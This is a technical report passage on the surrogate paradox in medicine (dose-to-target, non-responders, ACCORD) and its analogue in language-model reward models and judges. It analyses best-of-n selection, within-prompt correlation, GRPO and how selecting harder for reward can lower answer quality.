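A surrogate can also mislead when a treatment's harm grows with the improvement in the surrogate. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, consider a treatment with a risk of lethal side effects. A larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict a better outcome if that risk is unrelated to how far the surrogate moves, but it may bring no gain in survival if the risk rises in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate.

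Confounding probably helps explain why a marker that predicts outcomes for breast cancer patients barely predicts which treatments improve those outcomes. The marker is pathological complete response, which means that pathologists find no invasive cancer in the tissue removed during surgery after drug treatment. Across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the hazard of a recurrence, death or similar event (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). But treatments' effects on the rate of complete responses accounted for only 3% of the variation between trials in their effects on these events (interval 0 to 25%).

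A patient with a less dangerous tumour is likely to respond completely and to live longer, whichever drug the doctor chooses. That is enough to produce a strong association between response and survival across patients, even if changing the response has no effect on survival. Buyse and colleagues call this association "individual-level surrogacy", a confusing name because the association is between different individuals. This report calls it a between-unit association. Critics of the 12-trial analysis objected that the trials were few, compared very different treatments and did not select patients by tumour type. These are reasons to doubt the 3% figure, but they do not make the association between patients evidence about treatments.

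Some surrogates pass both tests. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, survival without a recurrence had a correlation of 0.90 with overall survival. Treatment effects on survival without a recurrence accounted for 85% of the variation in treatment effects on overall survival.

Another explanation, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors react to the surrogate. After surgery, a doctor may treat patients who did not have a complete response more aggressively. If that treatment works, patients given a drug that produced fewer complete responses can survive as long as those given a drug that produced more, even if the surrogate is a true cause of survival. Under treat-to-target, doctors react to the surrogate in this way at every visit.

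An invented example illustrates the last of VanderWeele's routes, effects on different people. A drug lowers a proxy by one unit in 60 of 100 patients and does not change it in the other 40. Lowering the proxy by one unit raises the risk of death by 1 percentage point in the 60, but would reduce it by 4 points in the 40. Averaged over all 100 patients, the drug lowers the proxy by 0.6 units, and lowering the proxy by one unit would reduce risk by 1 point. Both averages look favorable, but the drug raises average risk by 0.6 points because it lowers the proxy only in the patients whom this harms.

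VanderWeele also gave conditions that rule out the average paradox. Let $T$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate, $Y$ the outcome (with higher values better for both) and $W$ the confounders. As Ma and colleagues restate them, the conditions are that

$$E(Y \mid t, s, w) \text{ never falls as } t \text{ or } s \text{ rises}, \qquad P(S > s \mid t, w) \text{ never falls as } t \text{ rises}.$$

Three conditions must therefore hold among people with the same confounders: treatment does not worsen the average outcome at a given surrogate value, a better surrogate value does not worsen the average outcome, and treatment does not make good surrogate values less likely. These conditions are hard to check when some confounders are unmeasured, so *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes criteria that use only observed data.

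A surrogate that passes such a test in one study may not be reliable in the next. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that existing conditions protect a later study only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely. In an analysis of 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they accounted for 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments, given after progression, can weaken the link.

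### The individual surrogate paradox

All these conditions concern averages, so a treatment can satisfy them and still harm a large minority. In the simplest version of what Ma and colleagues call the *individual surrogate paradox*, the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse and a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse, yet the treatment makes some people's outcomes worse. In a more general version, each step may harm some people, and the paradox occurs if the treatment harms more people than the two steps together.

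Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a plausible example. In people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, it substantially reduces the risk of stroke, and avoiding a stroke helps people live longer. But some patients who take it have major bleeding, which can kill them.

Ma and colleagues also construct a population in which treatment harms 23.5% of people, helps 26.5% and makes no difference to the rest. On average, treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points, so the average paradox is absent. The population passes the Prentice criterion, a standard test of whether treatment still predicts the outcome once the surrogate is known. With or without treatment, 50% of people with the worse surrogate value have a good outcome, as do 75% of those with the better value.

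The source of the harm follows from a short calculation. Write $Y_{t,s}$ for the outcome one person would have with treatment $t$ (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and surrogate value $s$, and $S_1$ and $S_0$ for that person's surrogate with and without treatment. The effect of treatment on this person is

$$Y_{1,S_1} - Y_{0,S_0} = \underbrace{(Y_{0,S_1} - Y_{0,S_0})}_{\text{through the surrogate}} + \underbrace{(Y_{1,S_1} - Y_{0,S_1})}_{\text{bypassing it}}.$$

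In the strict version of the individual paradox, treatment never worsens the surrogate and a better surrogate never does harm. The first bracket, the effect through the surrogate, therefore cannot be negative, so anyone whom treatment harms must be harmed by the second, the effect that bypasses the surrogate. Confounding cannot explain this harm because it misleads the researcher without affecting the patient. Differences between people cannot explain it either, because that would require someone whose surrogate worsens under treatment or who is harmed by a better surrogate.

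Only one of the existing criteria that Ma and colleagues examined rules out the individual paradox without further assumptions. It requires that the surrogate take just two values and that treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Blood sugar and blood pressure don't meet the first condition because they take many values, and most drugs have side effects, which can violate the second by affecting the outcome in other ways.

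*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomization reveals how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not how one person's outcome with treatment relates to that same person's outcome without it. A trial therefore cannot show exactly how many people a treatment harmed, but it can limit the possible range. If the outcome is death, the share of people harmed is at least the treated group's death rate minus the control group's, and at most the treated group's death rate.

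In ACCORD, 5.0% of patients died with the lower target and 4.0% with the standard one. Leaving chance aside, between 1% and 5% of patients would have died during the trial with the lower target but survived it with the standard one. If the figure was 1%, the lower target saved nobody. If it was 5%, the lower target also saved 4%, and no patient would have died with both. The death rates alone are not enough to tell where in that range the true figure lies.

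### One target, two kinds of patient

The non-responder hypothesis gives a specific reason why harm might fall on particular people. In an example with invented numbers, every patient starts with the same proxy value and the same risk of death. Each unit of reduction in the proxy from a drug lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and each unit of dose raises it by 0.5 points because of side effects that do not act through the proxy.

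Patients differ only in their response, $k$, which is how far one unit of dose lowers the proxy. For 75% of patients, the responders, $k = 1$. For the other 25%, the non-responders, $k = 0.25$. A dose $d$ changes a patient's risk by

$$\Delta R = -kd + 0.5d = (0.5 - k)\,d.$$

The doctor now wants every patient's proxy to fall by 2 units, which takes a dose of $d = 2/k$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{k} - 2.$$

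A responder needs a dose of 2. Lowering the proxy reduces the risk by 2 points and the side effects add 1, so the risk falls by 1 point. A non-responder needs a dose of 8 to reach the same proxy value and gets the same 2-point benefit, but the side effects add 4 points, so the risk rises by 2. The average change is $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 2 = -0.25$ points, so the policy lowers the population's average risk while raising the risk for the quarter who are non-responders.

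Treatment helps a patient only if $1/k < 2$, or $k > 0.5$, whatever the size of the target. An easier target reduces the harm to a non-responder but never turns it into a benefit, because each unit of dose does 0.5 points of harm and only 0.25 points of good.

If non-responders make up a share $p$ of the population, the average change in risk is $-(1-p) + 2p = 3p - 1$. When $p$ is below one third, the policy helps on average, and the surrogate paradox occurs only at the individual level. When $p$ is above one third, the policy harms on average, so the example is also the paradox that Chen and colleagues defined. The drug and the proxy are the same in both cases, so a treatment policy that was beneficial on average in one trial could do harm on average in a clinic with more non-responders.

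A calculation based on the average patient would miss most of the problem. The mean of $k$ is about 0.81, and a patient with that response would need a dose of about 2.5 and gain 0.77 points, three times the true average gain. The dose needed is proportional to $1/k$, which rises steeply as $k$ falls, so a few poor responders greatly raise the average dose.

| Policy | Dose: responders, non-responders | Fall in proxy | Change in risk (points) | Average change in risk (points) |
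|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower proxy by 2 | 2, 8 | 2, 2 | −1, +2 | −0.25 |
| Lower proxy by 2, dose capped at 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 | −1, +1 | −0.50 |
| Lower proxy by 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | −0.5, +1 | −0.125 |
| Same dose for everyone | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 0.875 | −1.75, +0.875 | −1.09 |

The last policy uses the same amount of the drug as the first, but spreads it evenly and produces about four times the benefit on average. This assumes that the benefit to responders keeps rising linearly beyond the target, which seldom happens for long with real treatments. The fixed target does worse because it gives less of the drug to the patients who benefit and more to the patients it harms.

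Testing the surrogate across trials would not expose the problem either. With this mix of patients and no cap on the dose, trials designed to lower the proxy by 1, 2 and 3 units would show average risk reductions of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 points. The effect on the proxy would perfectly predict the effect on the outcome, which is the strongest evidence for validating a surrogate. Yet each trial would harm a quarter of its treated patients.

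The example assumes that non-responders resist the drug's effect on the proxy but not its side effects, which may often be false. If they instead respond poorly because less of the drug reaches their tissues, and each unit of dose therefore raises their risk by $0.5k$ points, the change in risk becomes $-kd + 0.5kd$. This is a reduction of 1 point for everyone who reaches the target, and a non-responder can take a dose of 8 with no more danger than a responder faces at 2. The outcome depends on how much benefit a patient gets for each unit of harm, and a weak response on the proxy is evidence only about the benefit. In TREAT, patients' initial response to darbepoetin did not predict the extra strokes, so the assumption should not be taken for granted.

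### Why lower values can still look better

Doctors cap the dose. If the cap is 4, non-responders lower their proxy by only 1 unit and miss the target, and their risk rises by 1 point. Responders still lower their proxy by 2 units, and their risk falls by 1 point.

Among the treated patients alone, those with lower proxy values would do better, as they did in ACCORD's intensive group. This comparison would exaggerate the benefit of a low value, because patients who differ by 1 unit on the proxy differ by 2 points of risk, while lowering the proxy by 1 unit itself reduces risk by only 1 point.

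Raising the non-responders' dose would be a mistake, though this pattern might persuade a doctor to do it. Lowering a non-responder's proxy by one more unit takes 4 more units of dose, which add 2 points of risk and remove 1. Among treated patients, the between-unit association is 2 points less risk for each unit the proxy is lower, while the within-unit association for a non-responder on this drug is 1 point more risk.

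The earlier invented table of resistant patients showed the same pattern, but because those patients were sicker from the start. Sorting treated patients by the value they achieved cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Finding no pattern doesn't rule out harm either. With a target of only 1 unit, everyone reaches it on a dose of 4 or less, so patients can't be sorted by the value they achieved, but the non-responders still take the same dose as under the capped policy and suffer the same harm.

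The capped example does not reproduce ACCORD's main result, because the average patient in the example still benefits. With the same numbers, more than half of the patients would have to be non-responders for the average effect to be harmful. That is possible, since about three quarters of ACCORD's intensive group were above their target after a year, but missing an ambitious target is much weaker evidence of resistance than a $k$ of 0.25.

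### Which form of Goodhart's law this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of the four forms of Goodhart's law, which help show what kind of failure the example is and what might fix it.

The regressional form comes from noise in the metric. Noise can lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but chance determines which patients are harmed. In the dose example, there is no measurement error and the same patients are harmed every time, so a more accurate blood test would not help them.

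The extremal form has two versions. In one, the relationship people learned is an approximation that works only near the values they observed, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. If blood sugar became dangerous below a certain level, a treatment target beneath that level would be a medical example. But in ACCORD, the death rate was higher among intensively treated patients with *higher* HbA1c, which counts against this as the main explanation in that trial.

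The dose example isn't extremal, because the effects of the proxy and the drug are linear throughout and every patient ends at the same proxy value, which may be ordinary. Only the non-responder's dose is unusual. If side effects worsened disproportionately at high doses, an extremal failure would add to the harm, but it would come from the high dose, and a doctor watching the proxy would see nothing unusual.

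In the causal form, acting on the system changes how the metric relates to the goal. The crudest way is to change the metric directly, as when a teacher alters a grade. Another is to act on something between the goal and the metric. If the goal is to cure an infection, a drug that reduces fever does this, because it interrupts the process by which infection raises temperature without treating the infection. The third way is to act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which affects their scores on two tests and makes one score a poorer guide to the other. They note that a stronger intervention of this kind can be less effective than a weaker one, even if the overall result is better than doing nothing.

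The dose example fits the causal form, and most closely matches the case of a shared cause. The dose lowers the proxy and separately raises the risk, so a low value reached through a large dose doesn't indicate the same risk as a naturally low value. The example differs from their simplest model because the proxy still causes the outcome, and each unit it falls removes a point of risk. Otherwise the drug would help nobody. A doctor who knew every number in the example except which patients were non-responders would still harm those patients by insisting on the target. Unlike the adversarial form, this failure doesn't require anyone to game the measure.

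Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from their own models that the dependence between a goal and a proxy's error can be of prime importance, and a fixed target makes this dependence extreme. If the measure $M$ is the fall in the proxy, the goal $G$ is the fall in risk, and the error $\xi$ is the risk added by side effects, then $M = G + \xi$. Once everyone has reached the target, $M$ is 2 for every patient, so $G = 2 - \xi$. Responders have an error of 1 and gain 1 point, while non-responders have an error of 4 and lose 2. The proxy no longer shows who is benefiting, because the doctor has adjusted each patient's dose until the proxy is the same for everyone.

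## Ranking answers to one prompt

Researchers can directly test whether a score that looks good across prompts also identifies the best answer to a single prompt by sampling several answers to that prompt and scoring them all. In most tests so far, such scores do this much worse than their overall results suggest.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Over all twenty answers, a certainty score has an AUROC of 0.9. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Within each question, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. This happens, for example, if the model answers the first question correctly nine times out of ten and the second only once, while every answer to the first gets the same high score and every answer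 to the second gets the same low score. The score then identifies the easier question but doesn't help choose among the answers to either.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help choose between answers to the same question. In an example from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it gave 95% confidence to every answer to an easy question and 5% to every answer to a hard one, it would be calibrated, but all its answers to any one question would have the same score.

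### The prompt's mean and the answer's remainder

Let $S_{x,i}$ be the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ its quality. In symbols, the split into a prompt's mean and an answer's remainder, or residual, is

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}.$$

Best-of-n depends only on the residuals, but the overall correlation depends on both parts. By the law of total covariance,

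$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[S \mid X],\, E[O \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,O \mid X)\big].$$

The first term measures whether prompts with higher average scores also have better answers on average. The second measures whether higher-scoring answers to the same prompt are better, averaged over prompts. Dividing the sum by the standard deviations of $S$ and $O$ gives the overall correlation, which the first term alone can make high. Landesberg argues that with any overall correlation between 0 and 1, selection can be anywhere from no better than random to perfect.

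### Best-of-four on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured both parts using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, as the judge instead of a specially trained reward model. GPT-5 read one answer at a time and gave it a score from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The 5,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers, three from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. The data also include a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main test. Landesberg used a reference score between 0 and 1, supplied with the data, as a stand-in for each answer's quality.

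This test gave the correlations of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. On these figures, agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes only about $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$ to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers.

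To find out what this costs, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices recovered:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}.$$

The three averages are the quality of the judge's picks, of random picks, and of the best answer to each prompt. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always picks the best answer, 0% for one that does only as well as random picking, and negative for one that does worse. On the earlier prompt, whose four answers had quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that always picked the second-best answer would have a recovery of $(0.70 - 0.7425)/(0.90 - 0.7425)$, or −27%.

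As the judge, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Landesberg's other results imply an average quality of about 0.76 for random picks, 0.78 for the judge's picks and 0.85 for perfect ones. The judge therefore did slightly better than random choice, so the study is not evidence that selection does harm on average.

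Ties are part of the problem because they leave the choice to chance. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% in the reference. But a simple model suggests that the weak correlation matters more. Suppose that, within each prompt, scores and quality are normally distributed in standard units, with correlation $\rho$ and no ties. An answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$, so the top-scoring answer has an expected quality of $\rho\,E[\max S]$. Since scores and quality have the same distribution, $E[\max S] = E[\max O]$, and the recovery is $\rho$. This predicts a recovery of 27% for GPT-5, only six points more than it achieved, although ties may also have lowered the correlation.

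The prediction holds up fairly well for five other judges, which Landesberg compared on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

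Recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation in every row. The overall correlation is always higher, so a developer who checked only that would overestimate recovery. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, recovered more than two thirds of the possible gain, so language-model judges are not inherently poor at selection.

Recalibrating the scores does not solve the problem. A recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order. When Landesberg applied one to the five judges, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but their recovery hardly changed.

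The main result is open to doubt because its reference scores probably came from a model rather than people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) had earlier used a very similar set of 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five kinds of answer, and its reference ratings came from GPT-5. Landesberg accepts that the later study's scores are only proxies for quality. A smaller test on 512 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, avoids this difficulty because every answer is either right or wrong. In that test the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and the recovery was 30%. The gap between the correlations was smaller because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem.

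Developers usually apply best-of-n to several answers from a single model, whereas the main test mixed answers from different models and instructions. Landesberg also tested answers from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's choices recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. This test used 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure could easily be far off.

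In the simple model above, with four answers and a correlation of 0.27, the judge's pick is slightly better than the average of the four overall, but worse on about 37% of prompts. These losses come from noise, so with a fresh set of answers they would fall on different prompts. In the dose example, by contrast, the treatment harmed the same patients, the non-responders, every time. Landesberg's results don't indicate that GPT-5 consistently prefers the worse answers on particular prompts, but four answers per prompt are too few to tell.

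### Comparing answers side by side

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by showing GPT-5 both answers together and asking for the better one. Compared with scoring the answers separately, this cut ties from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference favored one answer. GPT-5 now chose an answer in 97.9% of these, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

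The 61.2% overstates what a developer could expect, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included the deliberately unhelpful answer, which the judge almost never preferred. When Landesberg added the unhelpful answers to the main data, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. But both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the pairs with an unhelpful answer cannot account for the whole improvement.

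The gain also did not carry over to a stricter test with four answers. A judge that compares pairs has to make six comparisons and combine them to choose among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain this way and 26.2% by scoring each answer separately. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as scoring did. GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times its result in the main study, so it is unwise to compare recovery figures across these experiments.

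Even a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers only partly predicts the results of optimizing for its score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the choices reversed, and treated each model in turn as the true standard for the others. They measured a reward model's accuracy by how often it agreed with the standard on pairs of answers, then used it to improve a language model and judged the results by the standard. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different results.

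The kind of prompt also mattered. For best-of-n on maths prompts, results correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs and at 0.29 with accuracy on ordinary chat pairs. A reward model's accuracy on chat is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will choose answers to a user's maths problem, even if every chat pair compares answers to the same prompt.

### Choosing answers across prompts

Bradley–Terry training determines a prompt's scores only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect best-of-n, but it matters for some tasks that compare answers to different prompts. For example, a developer who wants training data may score a large pool of answers to many prompts and keep the best 30%. Suppose one prompt's answers score 5 and 4 and another's score 2 and 1. Adding 5 to both of the second prompt's scores changes neither prompt's best answer, but a developer who keeps the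 top two of the four answers will now keep the second prompt's answers instead of the first's.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the prompt-level part of the score is useful for such filtering. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the highest-scoring 30% of answers. Across six reward models, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then had other models write more answers to each prompt and subtracted those answers' average score from each of the original four scores. This left the order of answers within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

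The loss also occurred on measures other than helpfulness ratings. On prompts with instructions that a program could check, subtracting the averages lowered the share of selected answers that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on news summaries, and one of the six reward models had none.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in what they learned about the average human rating of each prompt's answers. Some learned the true averages, some learned averages shuffled among prompts, and some learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained only on differences were slightly better at ranking two answers to one prompt than those trained on the true averages (76.1% correct against 75.3%). But the answers they selected from the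 whole pool were rated 0.118 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160).

A reward model that is good at one of these tasks may thus be mediocre at the other, so an answer's high rank in the pool is weak evidence that it is the best available answer to its prompt. It may rank high because models generally answer that prompt well, and another answer to the same prompt may be better.

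The prompt's constant also drops out of a common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Adding the same constant to every reward raises $r_i$ and $\bar r$ equally and leaves $A_i$ unchanged. As *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out, this removes the offsets that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. GRPO, like best-of-n, therefore relies on the score's differences within prompts. Landesberg expects a judge that ranks answers poorly within prompts to make such training noisier or slower, but did not run any training to check.

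### Scoring an answer without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models rely on the question when ranking answers to it. They sampled many solutions to each of a set of maths problems and had reward models score the solutions with and without the problem statement. Removing the problem statement changed the ranking less than any other alteration they tried, including deleting the first half of each solution.

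Hiding the question had a correspondingly small effect on best-of-n for one family of reward models. With no selection, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.4% correct over four sets of problems. Picking the best of 16 solutions with a small reward model raised this to 66.5% when the reward model saw the question and 66.1% when it did not. A reward model built on Llama lost more. Picking from eight solutions, it raised a weaker model's score from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it, so about 70% of the gain remained.

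Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on internal consistency, not on whether they answer the question. This somewhat overstates their results. A written solution to a maths problem usually includes the problem's numbers and the quantity to be found, so a reward model can often reconstruct the question from the answer. When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, the Llama-based reward model's picks were correct only 24.0% of the time, slightly worse than with no selection, so the model evidently did use the question when it had one.

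Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that the question matters more for comparing prompts than for ranking answers to one prompt. With the original prompts, the reward models' average score for a prompt correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When one generic instruction replaced every prompt, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The two studies used different reward models and kinds of task, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the split between mean and residual, because a reward model could use the question mostly to set the general level of its scores and use each answer's text to rank the answers.

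The prompts most at risk from this are those the language model tends to misread. If several of its answers coherently solve a slightly different problem and one less tidy answer solves the user's problem, a reward model that attends mainly to coherence may pick one of the coherent but wrong answers. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Their averages show that selecting answers without the question still improves results overall, but it could make them worse on prompts like these.

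## How selecting harder for reward affects each prompt

In Landesberg's main test, a judge whose scores correlated only weakly with quality within prompts still did slightly better than chance at picking one answer out of four. Developers can sample far more answers than that. As the number sampled (n) grows, the result depends more on answers with extreme scores, so selection that improves the answer to a prompt at n = 4 can make it worse at n = 256.

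### The value of best-of-n

Take one prompt and rank every answer the language model might give by its score. Let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, so that an answer at $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of the others. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at that position. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that all $n$ sampled answers fall below $u$ is $u^n$. The winner's position therefore has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the expected quality of the answer that the user gets is

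$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to work out when a larger n does harm. At $n = 1$ every position has equal weight, and $V(1)$ is the quality of a random answer. At $n = 64$ the winner comes from the top 1% of answers by reward with probability $1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$. At $n = 256$ that probability is 92%, so a reward model can rank the other 99% of answers perfectly and still choose badly.

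For a smooth $Q$, one more sample changes the expected quality by

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, Q'(u)\, du.$$

The new answer changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far, and the gain is then the difference in $Q$ between their positions. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the old winner is below $u$ and the new answer is above it. This probability is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so whether the 65th sample helps or harms depends mainly on the slope of $Q$ around the 98th percentile.

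Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ never has more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ never falls as the score rises, taking more samples never lowers $V$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another sample doesn't raise $V$.

### What a very high score implies

An answer can get a very high score because it is very good or because the reward model has made a large error in its favor. Which explanation is more likely depends on how common large errors are. Suppose that answers are either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), and that the score is the quality plus an independent error with density $f$. A score of $s$ then requires an error of $s - 1$ if the answer is right and $s$ if it is wrong, and Bayes' rule gives

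$$\text{odds that the answer is right} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.$$

If half of all answers are right, the chance that an answer with score $s$ is right is as follows.

| Distribution of errors | $s = 3$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 75% | 60% | 53% |

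Gui and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, selection keeps raising quality towards the maximum, though very slowly. With exponential tails, quality levels off above the average. With heavy tails, a sufficiently extreme score carries almost no information about quality, so quality falls back to that of a random answer. With the t-distributed errors in the table, the best n is 11. As n increases beyond 11, the user gradually loses the benefit of selection but never does worse than with a random answer.

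Selection can do worse than random choice if the noise is largest for wrong answers. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Right answers score higher on average, but nearly every answer that scores 10 is wrong, because 10 is five standard deviations above the mean for wrong answers and nine above it for right ones. As n grows, the chance of returning a right answer falls towards zero.

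Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this reversal sets in. Suppose that right answers' average score is higher by $\Delta$ and wrong answers' standard deviation is larger by $\delta$. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

$$n^\star = e^{\Delta^2/(2\delta^2)}.$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations half a point apart, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviations are a quarter of a point apart, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. An n that is safe for one prompt could therefore be far too large for another with very similar scores.

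Increasing $n$ from 1 to 2 improves results on a prompt if right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. Further increases eventually help or hurt depending on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores. Yano and colleagues combine these two conditions into four typical patterns.

| Do right answers usually outscore wrong ones? | Which answers get the highest scores? | Accuracy as n grows |
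|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Rises |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| No | Right | Falls, then rises |
| No | Wrong | Falls |

Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they judge pairs of answers, but this accuracy determines only the effect of the first step in selecting harder. Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a language model and a maths or coding problem. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. These are the conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall as selection gets harder.

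### A rising average with a losing minority

The formula for $V(n)$ also holds for the average over many prompts, with $Q$ averaged in the same way, but this average can conceal opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose that on 80% of prompts quality rises with the score, $Q(u) = u$, and on the other 20% the reward model's ranking is exactly reversed, $Q(u) = 1 - u$. Integrating gives $V(n) = n/(n+1)$ for the majority and $1/(n+1)$ for the minority.

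| n | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

From $n = 1$ to $n = 16$, the overall average rises from 0.50 to 0.76, while the average for the minority falls from 0.50 to 0.06. The averaged $Q$ is $0.2 + 0.6u$, which increases over the whole range of $u$, so a developer who looked only at that curve would see no reason to limit $n$. The overall average would keep rising as long as the minority was smaller than half.

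The same prompts do worse however often the developer repeats the sampling, like the non-responders in the dose example. But every prompt gets the same n, so the harm does not depend on selecting harder for reward on some prompts than on others.

Using 16 samples for the majority and one for the minority would give an average of 0.85. But the developer may not be able to tell from the scores alone which group a prompt belongs to, because both groups can have identical score distributions. To tell them apart, the developer would have to know how good the answers are.

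### Simulations, maths and code

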